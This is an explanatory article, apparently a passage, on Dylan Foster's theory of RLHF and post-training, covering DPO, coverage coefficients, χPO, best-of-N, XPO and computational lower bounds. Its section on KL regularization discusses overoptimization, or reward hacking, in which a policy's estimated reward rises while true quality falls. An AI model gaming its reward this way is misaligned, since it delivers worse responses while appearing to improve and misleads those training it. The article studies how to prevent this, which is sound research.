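# Dylan J. Foster on what learning theory implies for RLHF and post-training

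## Background: post-training, coverage and what Foster wants from theory

Dylan J. Foster is a principal researcher at Microsoft Research who works on the theory of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from the results of its own actions. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (Foster and Rakhlin, 2023), a set of lecture notes that has since grown into a monograph, presents a statistical theory of how to learn from few interactions. His Microsoft Research profile, *Dylan Foster*, places him in the New York City lab, working from the New England office. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, November 2026), on which Foster is last author, also lists him at Microsoft Research, but the current version of the monograph lists him at the University of California, Berkeley.

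Since 2024 Foster has applied this theory to language models. In pre-training, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text. In post-training, which follows, developers use demonstrations, preferences or rewards to change how the model responds. The model they start from is called the base model. Foster and his co-authors study how much feedback and computation post-training needs, and how much these requirements depend on what the base model can already do.

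### From preferences to an objective

Theorists treat the language model as a policy, a rule that assigns probabilities to responses given a prompt. They write $\pi(y \mid x)$ for the probability of response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the base model, which they call the reference policy. In the simplest version of the theory, a whole response counts as one action. The model receives a prompt, produces a response, and gets one reward. This is hard because there are so many possible responses. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{470}$ responses of 100 tokens.

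In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward comes from preferences. A person, or an AI standing in for one, sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better. The usual assumption about these labels is the Bradley-Terry model, in which each response has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$ and the rater prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}}.$$

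The probability that one response beats another depends only on the gap between their rewards. Two equally good responses each have a 50% chance of winning, a gap of 1 gives the better response a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. One label is therefore weak evidence of which response is better, so it matters how many labels an algorithm needs.

Maximizing the hidden reward outright would be risky, because the algorithm has only an estimate of it. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, note that an estimated reward is accurate only near the kind of responses that raters have judged, and that a model free to chase it can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. The standard objective therefore subtracts a penalty:

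$$J_\beta(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta \cdot \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The first term is the average reward of the policy's responses. The second is the KL divergence, the average over those same responses of $\log\left(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\right)$, which is zero when the two policies agree and grows as the trained policy concentrates on responses that the base model rarely gives. The weight $\beta$ sets the price of moving away. This is KL regularization, and the policy that maximizes the objective has an exact formula:

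$$\pi^*_\beta(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. The best policy is the base model with each response scaled up according to its reward. A response to which the base model gives no probability at all stays at zero.

Early RLHF reached for this optimum in two stages. Developers fitted a separate reward model to the labels, then trained the policy against it with a reinforcement learning algorithm, usually PPO (proximal policy optimization), which improves a policy in small steps. Rafailov and colleagues found a way to skip the reward model, which they named DPO, for Direct Preference Optimization. Turning the formula around expresses the reward in terms of the policy: $r(x,y) = \beta \log\left(\pi^*_\beta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\right) + \beta \log Z(x)$. The awkward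 quantity $Z(x)$, a sum over every possible response, is the same for both responses in a pair, and since Bradley-Terry depends only on the gap between their rewards, it cancels. What remains is a loss that the developer can compute from the policy and the base model alone. Let $s(y) = \beta \log\left(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\right)$ be the policy's implicit reward for a response. The loss is then

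$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(s(y_w) - s(y_l)\big)\big],$$

where $y_w$ is the response the rater preferred, $y_l$ the one the rater rejected, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Each training step makes the preferred response more likely and the rejected one less likely, relative to the base model, and the step is larger where the policy currently ranks the pair the wrong way round. In experiments on controlling sentiment, summarizing text and answering in dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found DPO at least as effective as the PPO pipeline. Its simplicity also made it a convenient object for theorists, and much of Foster's work on post-training starts from it.

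### The coverage coefficient

How much work the objective demands depends on the distance between the base model and the optimum. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, measure that distance with the coverage coefficient,

$$C_{\text{cov}} = \sup_{x,y} \frac{\pi^*_\beta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)},$$

the largest factor by which the optimal policy raises the probability of any response, over all prompts. A low value means good coverage. Informally, they explain, it is the number of responses one must draw from the base model before a high reward turns up by chance.

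Suppose a prompt has one good response, with reward 1, and every other response has reward 0. The base model produces the good response once in 10,000 tries. At $\beta = 0.1$, the formula multiplies that response's weight by $e^{10}$, about 22,000, raising it from 0.0001 to about 2.2. The other responses keep a total weight of just under 1, so dividing by the sum gives the good response a probability of about 69%. At $\beta = 0.2$, the multiplier is only $e^5$, about 148, and the probability is about 1.5%.

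| $\beta$ | Probability of the good response at the optimum | $C_{\text{cov}}$ | Best attainable $J_\beta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | over 99.99% | about 10,000 | 0.54 |
| 0.1 | about 69% | about 6,900 | 0.12 |
| 0.2 | about 1.5% | about 146 | 0.003 |

Doubling $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.2 turns a policy that usually gets the answer right into one that almost never does. The coverage coefficient nevertheless improves, falling sharply, although the base model has not changed and the good response is as rare as before. It falls because the optimal policy under the heavier penalty puts little probability on the good response. So $C_{\text{cov}}$ describes the base model relative to a particular target policy, and comparing two values means little unless both use the same $\beta$. With rewards between 0 and $R_{\max}$, it can never exceed $e^{R_{\max}/\beta}$, however poor the base model.

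The last column matters for reading the theorems, which typically guarantee a policy whose $J_\beta$ is within some small $\varepsilon$ of the best possible. At $\beta = 0.2$ the base model already meets that standard for any $\varepsilon$ above 0.003, so there is almost nothing to learn. The interesting cases have a small $\beta$, which leaves the policy free to move far from the base model. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024) say in *Exploratory Preference Optimization* that they care about this regime because new behaviour can appear there.

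### Where the responses come from

The objective doesn't specify how an algorithm should find the good response. In offline alignment, the developer uses a fixed set of labelled responses and collects no new feedback. In the standard theoretical setting, those responses come from the base model. If the dataset in the example has 1,000 pairs, or 2,000 responses, there is about an 18% chance that it contains the good one. If it doesn't, every comparison is between two worthless responses, so the labels are random and no training method can use them to identify the good response.

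Online alignment collects feedback as the model changes. Xie and colleagues analyse the example of Online DPO, which in each round samples two responses from the current policy, has a rater label them, adds the pair to the data and reruns DPO on all of it. This helps a great deal once the good response has appeared, since the policy then produces it more often and gathers more evidence about it. Until then, the algorithm is in much the same position as the offline one, because each draw has a roughly 1 in 10,000 chance of producing the good response. Xie and colleagues call this passive exploration because the algorithm samples directly from the current policy and does nothing to encourage new responses.

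Deliberate (or active) exploration means choosing responses because feedback on them would be informative. The idea is much older than language models. In the monograph's running example, a doctor treats a series of patients and sees only the effect of the treatment each one received. A doctor who always prescribes whatever looks best so far may never find out that another drug works better, so it helps to sometimes prescribe a drug whose effect is still uncertain. Similarly, a language model can explore by trying responses to which the current policy assigns low probability but which the evidence has not ruled out. Xie and colleagues' algorithm, XPO, does this by adding a term to the DPO loss.

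The hope is that checking an answer is easier than producing one. A person or a proof checker can often recognize a correct proof that neither could have written, so a model that repeatedly proposes answers and gets feedback on them might in principle go beyond its human training data. Foster and colleagues distinguish two kinds of efficiency in this process. Data efficiency concerns the number of feedback labels, which are often slow or expensive to get. Computational efficiency concerns the number of samples the algorithm draws from the model, along with its running time. Deliberate exploration can reduce the number of labels needed where coverage is poor, but they go on to prove that coverage still sets a minimum amount of computation.

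### What Foster asks of theory

Foster described what he wants from this kind of work in Microsoft Research's *Abstracts* (2024), a podcast episode recorded for that December's NeurIPS conference. The episode discusses *Reinforcement Learning under Latent Dynamics* (2024), which studies agents that receive complicated observations of a simple world and doesn't involve language models. Foster's example is the video game Pong, where the state is only the ball's position and velocity and the paddles' positions, but the agent sees a screen full of pixels. The agent has to learn to infer the state from the image, which takes data it can only get by exploring the game, but it can't explore well until it can infer the state accurately.

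Foster says in the interview that the aim is to find the algorithm design principles that let an agent explore an unknown environment and learn as quickly as possible. Earlier theory produced a separate algorithm and paper for each way of modelling the hidden world, which Foster considers too slow for anyone who wants to try several models and see what works. He and his co-authors asked whether one could take an existing algorithm for the simple world, where the agent sees the state directly, and plug it into a general procedure that handles images. For most of the well-studied cases the answer was no, because problems that are tractable in the simple world can require vastly more interaction once the agent sees only images.

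The impossibility result shows that the problem needs further assumptions, which Foster says narrows the space other researchers have to search for efficient algorithms. The paper then gives some assumptions under which the modular approach does work. Foster calls these positive results "a proof of concept" and expects that practical algorithms will take much more research. It is reasonable to judge his later papers on language models by the same standard, since many of them also pair a lower bound with an algorithm that works under stated conditions.

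Theory has produced usable principles before. Huang and colleagues point out that PPO and its predecessor TRPO drew directly on guarantees that Sham Kakade and John Langford had proved for earlier, theoretical algorithms. Foster and Rakhlin's SquareCB, a method for problems with one decision per round, is another example. It uses any regression model to predict each option's reward, then gives an option less probability the further its prediction falls below the best. SquareCB is included in Vowpal Wabbit, the engine behind Microsoft's Azure Personalizer, and in Meta's Pearl library. Post-training is formally also a problem with one decision per round. But while an algorithm can score every option in a short list of treatments or news articles, a prompt has too many possible responses to score each one.

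In the same interview Foster makes a stronger claim, that "current algorithms do not actually explore very deliberately". He is talking about deep reinforcement learning, which combines neural networks with trial and error and produced the Atari results of the 2010s. He argues that those gains came more from the ability of neural networks to generalize than from the learning algorithms, which arguably need far more experience than a person would. He concludes that the field may be far from its limits, and that better algorithms could be transformative in many domains. This is an informed judgement about games and control. Foster and his co-authors make a separate claim in their papers about PPO and Online DPO, that popular methods for language models also explore passively.

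Langford, whose early work influenced PPO, makes a similar case about efficiency in an undated blog post, *Headroom for AI development*. At roughly one token of language per second, a child would need 31 years to take in a billion tokens. Langford estimates, based on outside speculation, that GPT-4 was trained on about 10,000 times that many. Langford thinks collecting data interactively might help close the gap and calls the idea largely unexplored. Langford credits Foster and Alex Lamb with helping to create the post, but the estimates and the argument are Langford's.

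Foster's own writing is more guarded than the podcast about whether deliberate exploration will pay off. In their monograph, Foster and Rakhlin review a decade of methods for exploring better than at random in deep reinforcement learning, and write that how much these methods matter in practice, and where, "remains unclear". They are equally unsure what part exploration will play now that AI systems start from powerful pre-trained models, though they expect it to remain a fundamental capability, perhaps in a form quite different from the classical one. Foster takes up the same uncertainty in the abstract for a March 2026 talk at Princeton, circulated by Lawrence (2026) in *ECE Seminar*. He asks which principles of today's training pipeline will carry over to systems that gather their own data, and where the field needs new ones.

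## 2024: Offline data, the KL penalty and deliberate exploration

In 2024 Foster and his co-authors wrote one paper on offline alignment and one on online alignment, with opposite recommendations for responses that the data barely cover. An offline algorithm gets no more labels, so it should distrust a high estimated reward on such a response. An online algorithm should try the response, because the next label will help show whether the estimate was right. Each paper's method is a one-line change to DPO.

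### Why a KL penalty doesn't prevent overoptimization

Overoptimization, also known as reward hacking, happens when a policy's estimated reward keeps rising during training while the true quality of its responses falls. The KL penalty is meant to limit this risk. DPO has the same risk because its implicit reward is also estimated from limited data.

In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, first circulated in July 2024, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) argue that the KL penalty is too weak. They ask whether overoptimization is unavoidable because the labels contain too little information, or whether existing algorithms make poor use of them. They find that a better algorithm can get much more out of the same data.

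The argument starts from how errors in the reward carry over from one policy to another. Let $\Delta(x,y)$ be the error in the estimated reward. Training makes this error small on average over the base model's responses, but what matters is its average over the new policy's responses. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality links the two:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}|\Delta| \;\le\; \sqrt{C^{\pi} \cdot \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[\Delta^2]}, \qquad C^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right].$$

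$C^\pi$ is the average factor by which the policy raises the probability of its own responses, whereas the coverage coefficient is the largest such factor. Up to constants, $C^\pi$ is the chi-squared ($\chi^2$) divergence between the policy and the base model, so a $\chi^2$ penalty grows with the possible error in the policy's estimated reward. The KL divergence averages the logarithm of the same factor. If a policy makes its responses 1,000 times more likely, $C^\pi$ is 1,000, but the KL divergence is only about 7. With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\beta = 0.1$, the best policy under a $\chi^2$ penalty can multiply a response's probability by at most around 11, up to a constant, compared with about 22,000 under the KL penalty.

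### χPO

DPO's implicit reward for a response is $\beta \log \rho$, where $\rho = \pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$. Huang and colleagues replace it with

$$\beta\,(\rho + \log \rho)$$

and leave the rest of the DPO loss alone, apart from clipping very large differences. They call the result χPO. The function applied to $\rho$ is the link function, and the new $\rho$ term in it is what adds the $\chi^2$ penalty. The logarithm has to stay for a technical reason. A pure $\chi^2$ penalty can push some probabilities to exactly zero, which breaks the algebra that lets DPO skip the reward model. A KL term of any positive weight keeps every probability above zero, and the guarantee is the same whatever that weight is.

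The change makes the algorithm pessimistic, meaning that it treats a response the data cover poorly as worse than its estimated reward suggests. The paper gives an example with one prompt and four possible responses, worked through here with 100 labelled pairs. The base model gives a safe response, with reward 1/2, half the time. It gives each of two rare responses 0.5% of the time, and otherwise gives a useless response with reward 0. One of the rare responses is excellent (reward 1) and the other is worthless, but the algorithm has no information in advance about which is which. There is about a 13% chance that neither appears in the data. The labels then don't show which is better, and the fitted reward may favour the worthless one.

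If it does, DPO's formula with $\beta = 0.05$ gives the worthless response a probability of over 99%. With the same mistaken reward and the same $\beta$, χPO gives it about 5% and the safe response about 95%. A larger $\beta$ helps DPO, but even its best setting, slightly above 0.2, gives the safe response only 83%. Huang and colleagues show that as the dataset grows, DPO's error shrinks exponentially more slowly than χPO's, even with the best $\beta$ for each. The example also reproduces a puzzling result that other researchers had reported, in which DPO makes preferred responses less likely. At $\beta = 0.05$, the safe response falls from 50% to under 1%, although raters usually preferred it to the worthless one.

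The general guarantee compares the trained policy $\hat\pi$ with any other policy $\pi^*$. With $n$ labelled pairs and a suitable $\beta$, the gap in true average reward $J$ satisfies

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \;\lesssim\; V e^{2R}\sqrt{\frac{C^{\pi^*}\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}.$$

Here $R$ is the largest possible reward, $V$ bounds the differences in implicit reward, $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the algorithm chooses among, and $\delta$ is the probability that the guarantee fails. The policy class must also contain the optimum of the penalized objective. The bound depends on coverage only through $C^{\pi^*}$, which theorists call single-policy concentrability, so χPO competes with any policy the data cover well, even if they cover other policies badly. Comparable guarantees for DPO depend on the worst-covered policy in the class.

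The guarantee still doesn't help when the data miss the good response. If the base model gives that response once in 10,000 tries, $C^{\pi^*}$ is 10,000 for a policy that always gives it. The best $\beta$ also depends on $C^{\pi^*}$, which a developer won't know. A $\beta$ chosen without it still gives a guarantee, but the bound then grows with $C^{\pi^*}$ instead of its square root. All of this assumes that preferences come from a hidden reward, which isn't the case if, for example, raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Huang and colleagues prove that without this assumption, no offline algorithm can achieve a single-policy guarantee in general.

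They tested χPO on summarizing Reddit posts, with a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model and GPT-4o as the judge. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each method won against a baseline, averaged over three training runs.

| $\beta$ | Passes over the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 | 55.8 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 | 50.3 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 | 38.0 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 | 14.7 |
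| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 | 3.4 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 | 0.5 |

The first row uses a standard setup for DPO, and the difference between the two methods there is within the noise. χPO holds up better when the developer trains for too long or sets $\beta$ too low. Part of this advantage comes from comparing them at equal $\beta$, where χPO's penalty is stronger. So the experiment is good evidence that χPO is easier to tune, but weak evidence that it beats DPO when both are well tuned.

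### Pessimism when choosing among samples

The same problem arises without any training. In best-of-N sampling, a developer draws $N$ responses from the base model and returns the one that a reward model scores highest. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, study what happens as $N$ grows. Let $\varepsilon^2$ be the reward model's mean squared error on the base model's responses. Up to constants and a logarithm, and with rewards between 0 and 1, best-of-N falls short of a comparison policy $\pi^*$ by at most

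$$\frac{C^{\pi^*}}{N} + \sqrt{N\varepsilon^2}.$$

More samples make it more likely that the candidates include a good response, which shrinks the first term. They also make it more likely that the candidates include a bad response that the reward model greatly overrates, which increases the second term. Suppose the base model gives a particular worthless response once in 10,000 tries and the reward model scores it 1 instead of 0. This mistake adds only 0.0001 to the mean squared error. But with $N = 10{,}000$, there is a 63% chance that the response is among the candidates, and best-of-N will then choose it unless another candidate also scores 1.

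Even with the best choice of $N$, the worst-case error scales as $\varepsilon^{2/3}$, while the theoretical limit scales as $\varepsilon$. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$, that is roughly 0.046 against 0.01, before constants. Best-of-N reaches the better rate when both the average and the largest ratio between the target policy and the base model are small.

Huang and colleagues reach the limit in general with an algorithm called InferenceTimePessimism, which applies the $\chi^2$ penalty at the moment of choosing. It draws $N$ responses and uses their estimated rewards $\hat r$ to compute a threshold $\lambda$. It then goes through the responses one at a time and accepts each with a probability proportional to $\max\{\hat r(x,y) - \lambda,\, 0\}$, returning the first one it accepts. This approximates the policy

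$$\pi(y \mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\cdot \max\left\{\frac{\hat r(x,y) - \lambda}{\beta},\, 0\right\},$$

which raises no response's probability by more than a factor of about $1/\beta$ when rewards lie between 0 and 1. At $\beta = 0.01$, the overrated response in the example comes out at most about 1% of the time, however large $N$ is. The number of samples needed also grows only as $1/\beta$. Imitating the KL-penalized policy by the same accept-or-reject method can take around $e^{1/\beta}$.

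In tests on mathematics and chemistry questions with the small model Phi-3-Mini, the benefit of InferenceTimePessimism depended on the reward model. On the grade-school problems of GSM8K, with the weakest reward model and $N = 8{,}192$, best-of-N lowered accuracy by 5.6% relative to the base model, while InferenceTimePessimism raised it by 0.9%. With the largest reward model, best-of-N raised accuracy by 13.1% and InferenceTimePessimism by 12.4%. Many of the differences were within noise, and the comparison used the best $\beta$ for InferenceTimePessimism but a fixed $N$ for best-of-N. Huang and colleagues suspect that right-or-wrong answers are a case where their theory predicts that best-of-N does well, and that grading whole proofs would show a larger difference between the methods.

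### What passive exploration misses

A developer who can keep collecting labels has a way out of the offline limit, provided the new responses are informative. Xie and colleagues, writing in May 2024, prove that Online DPO may go a very long time without producing any. Their Proposition 2.1 needs only one prompt and two responses. The good response has reward 1 and the ordinary one 1/2, and the base model gives the good one with probability $e^{-1/(8\beta)}$. While Online DPO samples two copies of the ordinary response, the loss is the same for every policy, so the data give it no reason to move and it can stay at the base model. With constant probability (about 37% in the proof) this continues for

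$$T = \tfrac{1}{2}\, e^{1/(8\beta)}$$

rounds, and throughout them the policy is at least 1/8 short of the best attainable value of the KL-regularized objective.

At $\beta = 0.02$ this is about 259 rounds, and at $\beta = 0.01$ about 134,000. At $\beta = 0.1$ it is fewer than two, so the result matters only when the penalty is small. The result is also a worst case in that the algorithm chooses between only two policies, the base model and the optimum, and the proof resolves every tie in favour of the base model.

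Online DPO fails here even though it samples on-policy in every round, meaning that the training responses come from the current model. Xie and colleagues attribute this, along with a similar failure of PPO, to the base model's poor coverage. This differs from the more familiar complaint about offline DPO, which researchers had found in several experimental papers to do worse than PPO because, they argued, it lacks on-policy sampling.

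### XPO

Xie and colleagues' algorithm, XPO, makes the current policy itself more adventurous. In each round it draws one response from the current policy and a second, $\tilde y$, from the base model, has a rater compare them, and then picks the next policy by minimizing

$$\alpha \sum_{i} \log \pi(\tilde y_i \mid x_i) \;+\; \sum_{i} \ell_{\text{DPO}}(\pi; i),$$

where $\ell_{\text{DPO}}(\pi; i)$ is the usual DPO loss on the $i$-th labelled pair and $\alpha$ sets the size of the exploration bonus. The first sum rewards a policy for giving less probability to responses the base model already produces. That probability has to go somewhere else, but the DPO loss stops it from going to responses that the labels have shown to be bad.

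This is a form of optimism, a standard principle in reinforcement learning in which an agent acts as if the best world consistent with the evidence were the real one. The agent gets a high reward if the guess is right and useful information if it is wrong. In DPO, a response's reward equals its implicit reward plus $\beta \log Z(x)$, which is also the highest value of the KL-regularized objective that any policy can reach on that prompt. If the reward of a familiar response stays fixed, a policy that gives it less probability must imply a larger $\beta \log Z(x)$. So among policies that fit the labels equally well, XPO's bonus favours the one that implies the highest attainable value.

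In the two-response example, the first round almost certainly yields two copies of the ordinary response, so the DPO loss is the same for the base model and the optimal policy. The bonus breaks the tie. At $\beta = 0.02$, the optimal policy gives the ordinary response a probability of less than one in 100 million, so its bonus term is far lower than the base model's, and XPO switches to the optimal policy in the second round. If the rare response had turned out to be bad, later comparisons would have counted against the switch.

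In general, XPO gets within $\varepsilon$ of the best KL-regularized objective after roughly $\kappa \log|\Pi| / \varepsilon^2$ rounds, with a further factor that is exponential in the reward range, as in χPO's bound. The quantity $\kappa$ is called coverability:

$$\kappa = \inf_{\mu}\, \sup_{\pi \in \Pi,\, x,\, y} \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)}.$$

The quantity $\kappa$ measures how well the best possible sampling distribution $\mu$ would cover all the policies in the class, and its definition doesn't include the base model. In the example, a $\mu$ that picks each response half the time gives $\kappa \le 2$, whereas the base model's coverage coefficient at $\beta = 0.02$ is about 518. The guarantee assumes that the policy class contains the optimum and that no policy in it differs too much from the base model.

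The theorem also assumes that the algorithm can find the minimum of its objective. The bonus makes that objective non-convex, so ordinary training may fail to reach the minimum, and Xie and colleagues expect it to become harder to find as $\beta$ shrinks. The theorem covers only the number of labels, not the computation this search requires. Foster and two co-authors showed in 2025 that no bonus of this kind can be computationally efficient in general.

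XPO keeps the KL penalty. Xie and colleagues call the choice of $\beta$ "important for safety and reliability", though they don't elaborate.

They also ran a small experiment, training an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model for three rounds with large batches. The baseline was the same procedure without the bonus. AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard measure the quality of chat responses, and GSM8K measures mathematics.

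| Model | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 9.1 | 9.4 | 73.5 |
| Iterative DPO, no bonus | 27.3 | 24.9 | 72.9 |
| XPO | 29.4 | 27.2 | 76.0 |
| Earlier model, four times the responses | 31.7 | 23.1 | 78.6 |

XPO is about two points ahead of the baseline on both chat tests. Xie and colleagues warn that win rates on these tests can vary by 3 to 4 points between training runs that differ only in their random seed, so the lead could be chance. The experiment also departs from the theory. It used $\beta = 0.1$, switched the bonus off in the third round, and drew both responses from the current policy. Xie and colleagues say that sampling both responses this way can stop the algorithm from exploring properly when $\beta$ is small. In the 2025 ICLR version, they describe their focus as "purely theoretical" and leave the experiment out of the main text, though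 they still call the algorithm highly practical.

### Can on-policy learning manage without a bonus?

In *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), including χPO co-author Jason D. Lee, argue for plain Online DPO. They object that exploration methods require "complex, often impractical objectives" and don't explain why simply switching to on-policy data already helps so much in practice.

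Their explanation is that coverage improves during training. If the first batch is large enough to contain some information about the target, the updated policy gives good responses more often. This makes the next batch more informative, and the error shrinks by a constant factor each round. Let $C$ be the worst-case coverage of the target over all policies at least as close to it as the starting policy. To get within $\varepsilon$ of the target policy's parameters, an offline learner may need about $C/\varepsilon^2$ labels. Online DPO needs about the larger of $C\log(R/\varepsilon)$ and $R^2/\varepsilon^2$, where $R$ is now the size of the parameter range. With $C = 10{,}000$, $R = 10$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, and ignoring constants, the offline learner may need a million labels, while online DPO needs about 46,000.

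This doesn't contradict Proposition 2.1, because every batch has to exceed a threshold that grows with $C$. Kim and colleagues accept that some such initial requirement is unavoidable when sampling from the base model, and cite Xie and colleagues for it. Their theorem describes how fast learning goes once good responses start to appear, while Proposition 2.1 is about the wait before that. If the base model gives a good response once in 100 tries, an ordinary batch will contain several, and a bonus adds little. If it gives one in a million, the first useful batch may require more labels than anyone can collect.

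Both results assume Bradley-Terry preferences and a policy class that contains the optimum. Kim and colleagues also assume that the policy is a softmax of a linear function of known, fixed features, and that these features vary enough under the target policy. In that setting the DPO loss is strongly convex, so each update is easy to compute. XPO's guarantee covers much more general policy classes, but its objective is non-convex.

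Kim and colleagues also propose a version with deliberate exploration. It draws half of each batch from a distribution, computed before training, that spreads its samples to estimate the reward in every direction of the feature space. This version does not depend on coverage and converges in two rounds. However, it requires solving an optimization problem over all possible responses for each prompt, and they leave open how to avoid this per-prompt computation.

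## 2025 and 2026: How much the base model must already contain

In March 2025 Foster asked on Bluesky whether reinforcement learning, after its successes in reasoning, can "discover truly new behaviors not already present in the base model". The post announced *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* In the theory, "new" behaviors are extremely rare responses, since the KL-regularized optimum never uses a response that the base model cannot produce. XPO gave grounds for optimism, because the number of labels it needs doesn't depend on the base model's coverage. But Foster and colleagues prove that when good responses are rare, any algorithm that uses few labels needs a lot of computation in the worst case, because it must draw an enormous number of samples to find one.

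### Counting samples separately from labels

Lower bounds on running time are hard to prove directly, so Foster and colleagues count how often an algorithm samples from the model. The algorithm can access the model only through a sampling oracle, an idealized procedure that returns one response per request. The weak oracle returns a response from the base model to any prompt the algorithm chooses, while the strong oracle also lets the algorithm sample from any policy in its class. Each response comes with its features $\phi(x,y)$, a list of $d$ numbers describing it. $T_{\text{comp}}$ is the number of responses the algorithm draws, and $T_{\text{data}}$ is the number for which it requests a reward. The algorithm can discard responses without requesting a reward, so $T_{\text{data}}$ can be much smaller than $T_{\text{comp}}$.

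The policies have the linear softmax form

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\langle \theta, \phi(x,y)\rangle/\beta}.$$

Training changes only $\theta$, a list of $d$ weights. If the true reward is $\langle \theta^*, \phi(x,y)\rangle$, then $\pi_{\theta^*}$ is exactly the optimal KL-regularized policy. A language model fits this description if the developer freezes every layer except the last. Relatively few labels are enough here, roughly $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ for XPO, because the reward for one response also constrains the rewards of others with similar features.

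### The lower bound

Informally, any algorithm in this framework that uses few labels must draw at least

$$T_{\text{comp}} \;\gtrsim\; \min\left\{C_{\text{cov}},\; e^{R_{\max}/\beta}\right\}$$

samples. The exponential term offers no escape, since $C_{\text{cov}}$ can never exceed it.

The exact theorem takes rewards with a range of 1, a single prompt and $Y$ possible responses. An algorithm that works on every such problem with coverage coefficient up to $C^*$ must either ask for at least $Y/8$ rewards or draw on the order of

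$$\min\left\{e^{\beta^2 d/2},\; e^{1/(2\beta)},\; C^*\right\}$$

samples, even with the strong oracle. Labelling an eighth of all responses is hopeless for text. The term containing $d$ drops out once $d \ge 1/\beta^3$. What remains has half the exponent of the informal version, so the theorem matters mainly when $\beta$ is small. It can force at most about 150 samples at $\beta = 0.1$, before constants, but about 22,000 at $\beta = 0.05$ and 70 billion at $\beta = 0.02$.

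The proof constructs a problem in which one good response is hidden among many. A policy $\pi_\theta$ gives this response a noticeable probability only if $\theta$ points almost exactly in the direction of $\theta^*$. The algorithm can either guess directions, which takes a number of guesses exponential in $d$, or sample from the base model until the response turns up, which takes about $C_{\text{cov}}$ draws. The problem has only one prompt, so the algorithm can't train on easier ones first. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out that a well-chosen sequence of prompts would help in a more favourable case.

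### SpannerSampling

Foster and colleagues also give an algorithm, SpannerSampling, whose sample count grows in proportion to $C_{\text{cov}}$ but whose label count doesn't depend on $C_{\text{cov}}$. It uses only the weak oracle and works in two phases.

The first phase collects a small, varied set of labelled pairs, which they call a spanner. For each prompt, the algorithm draws pairs of responses from the base model and computes the difference $v$ between their features. It then measures how new this difference is:

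$$v^\top \Sigma^{-1} v, \qquad \Sigma = \lambda I + \sum_j v_j v_j^\top,$$

where the $v_j$ are the differences it has already kept. With $\lambda = 1$, a difference of length 1 in a completely new direction scores 1. It scores 1/2 if the algorithm already has one copy of it, and 1/10 if it has nine. When a pair scores above a threshold, the algorithm asks for its two rewards, keeps it and moves on to the next prompt. A space with $d$ dimensions has room for only so many new directions, so the number of labelled pairs has a ceiling however many pairs the algorithm draws. It can therefore keep sampling until rare responses appear without spending more labels.

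In the second phase, the algorithm repeatedly fits a reward model to all its labels by least squares. For each new prompt, it draws a comparison response from the base model, then a second response from a policy that favours higher estimated reward. If the difference between a candidate and the comparison response lies in a direction that the spanner covers poorly, the algorithm sets the estimated reward gap between them to zero. Without this truncation, the fitted reward might greatly overrate a response the base model almost never produces, and the algorithm could then use far more than $C_{\text{cov}}$ draws trying to produce it.

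The algorithm uses rejection sampling to sample from the truncated policy. It draws candidates from the base model and accepts each with a probability proportional to $e^{\hat g/\beta}$, where $\hat g$ is the truncated gap. It then labels the pair made up of the accepted response and the comparison response, refits the reward model and repeats. Unlike XPO, SpannerSampling does most of its exploring when it chooses which pairs to label, and it gives uncertain responses no bonus afterwards.

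Up to constants and logarithms, it needs

$$T_{\text{data}} \approx \frac{R_{\max}^2}{\beta}\cdot\frac{d^2}{\min\{\varepsilon,\beta\}}, \qquad T_{\text{comp}} \approx C_{\text{cov}}\cdot\frac{R_{\max}^2}{\beta^2}\cdot T_{\text{data}}^2.$$

With $d = 10$, $R_{\max} = 1$, $\beta = 0.1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, that is 20,000 labels and 40 billion samples for each unit of $C_{\text{cov}}$. The algorithm is efficient in the theorist's sense that its requirements don't grow exponentially with $d$, but nobody would run it as it stands. Using the policy it returns also takes a lot of computation, because each response requires about $C_{\text{cov}}$ draws from the base model. The algorithm uses the value of $C_{\text{cov}}$ to set the number of draws, so a developer would have to substitute an upper bound.

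### Why a better training loss isn't enough

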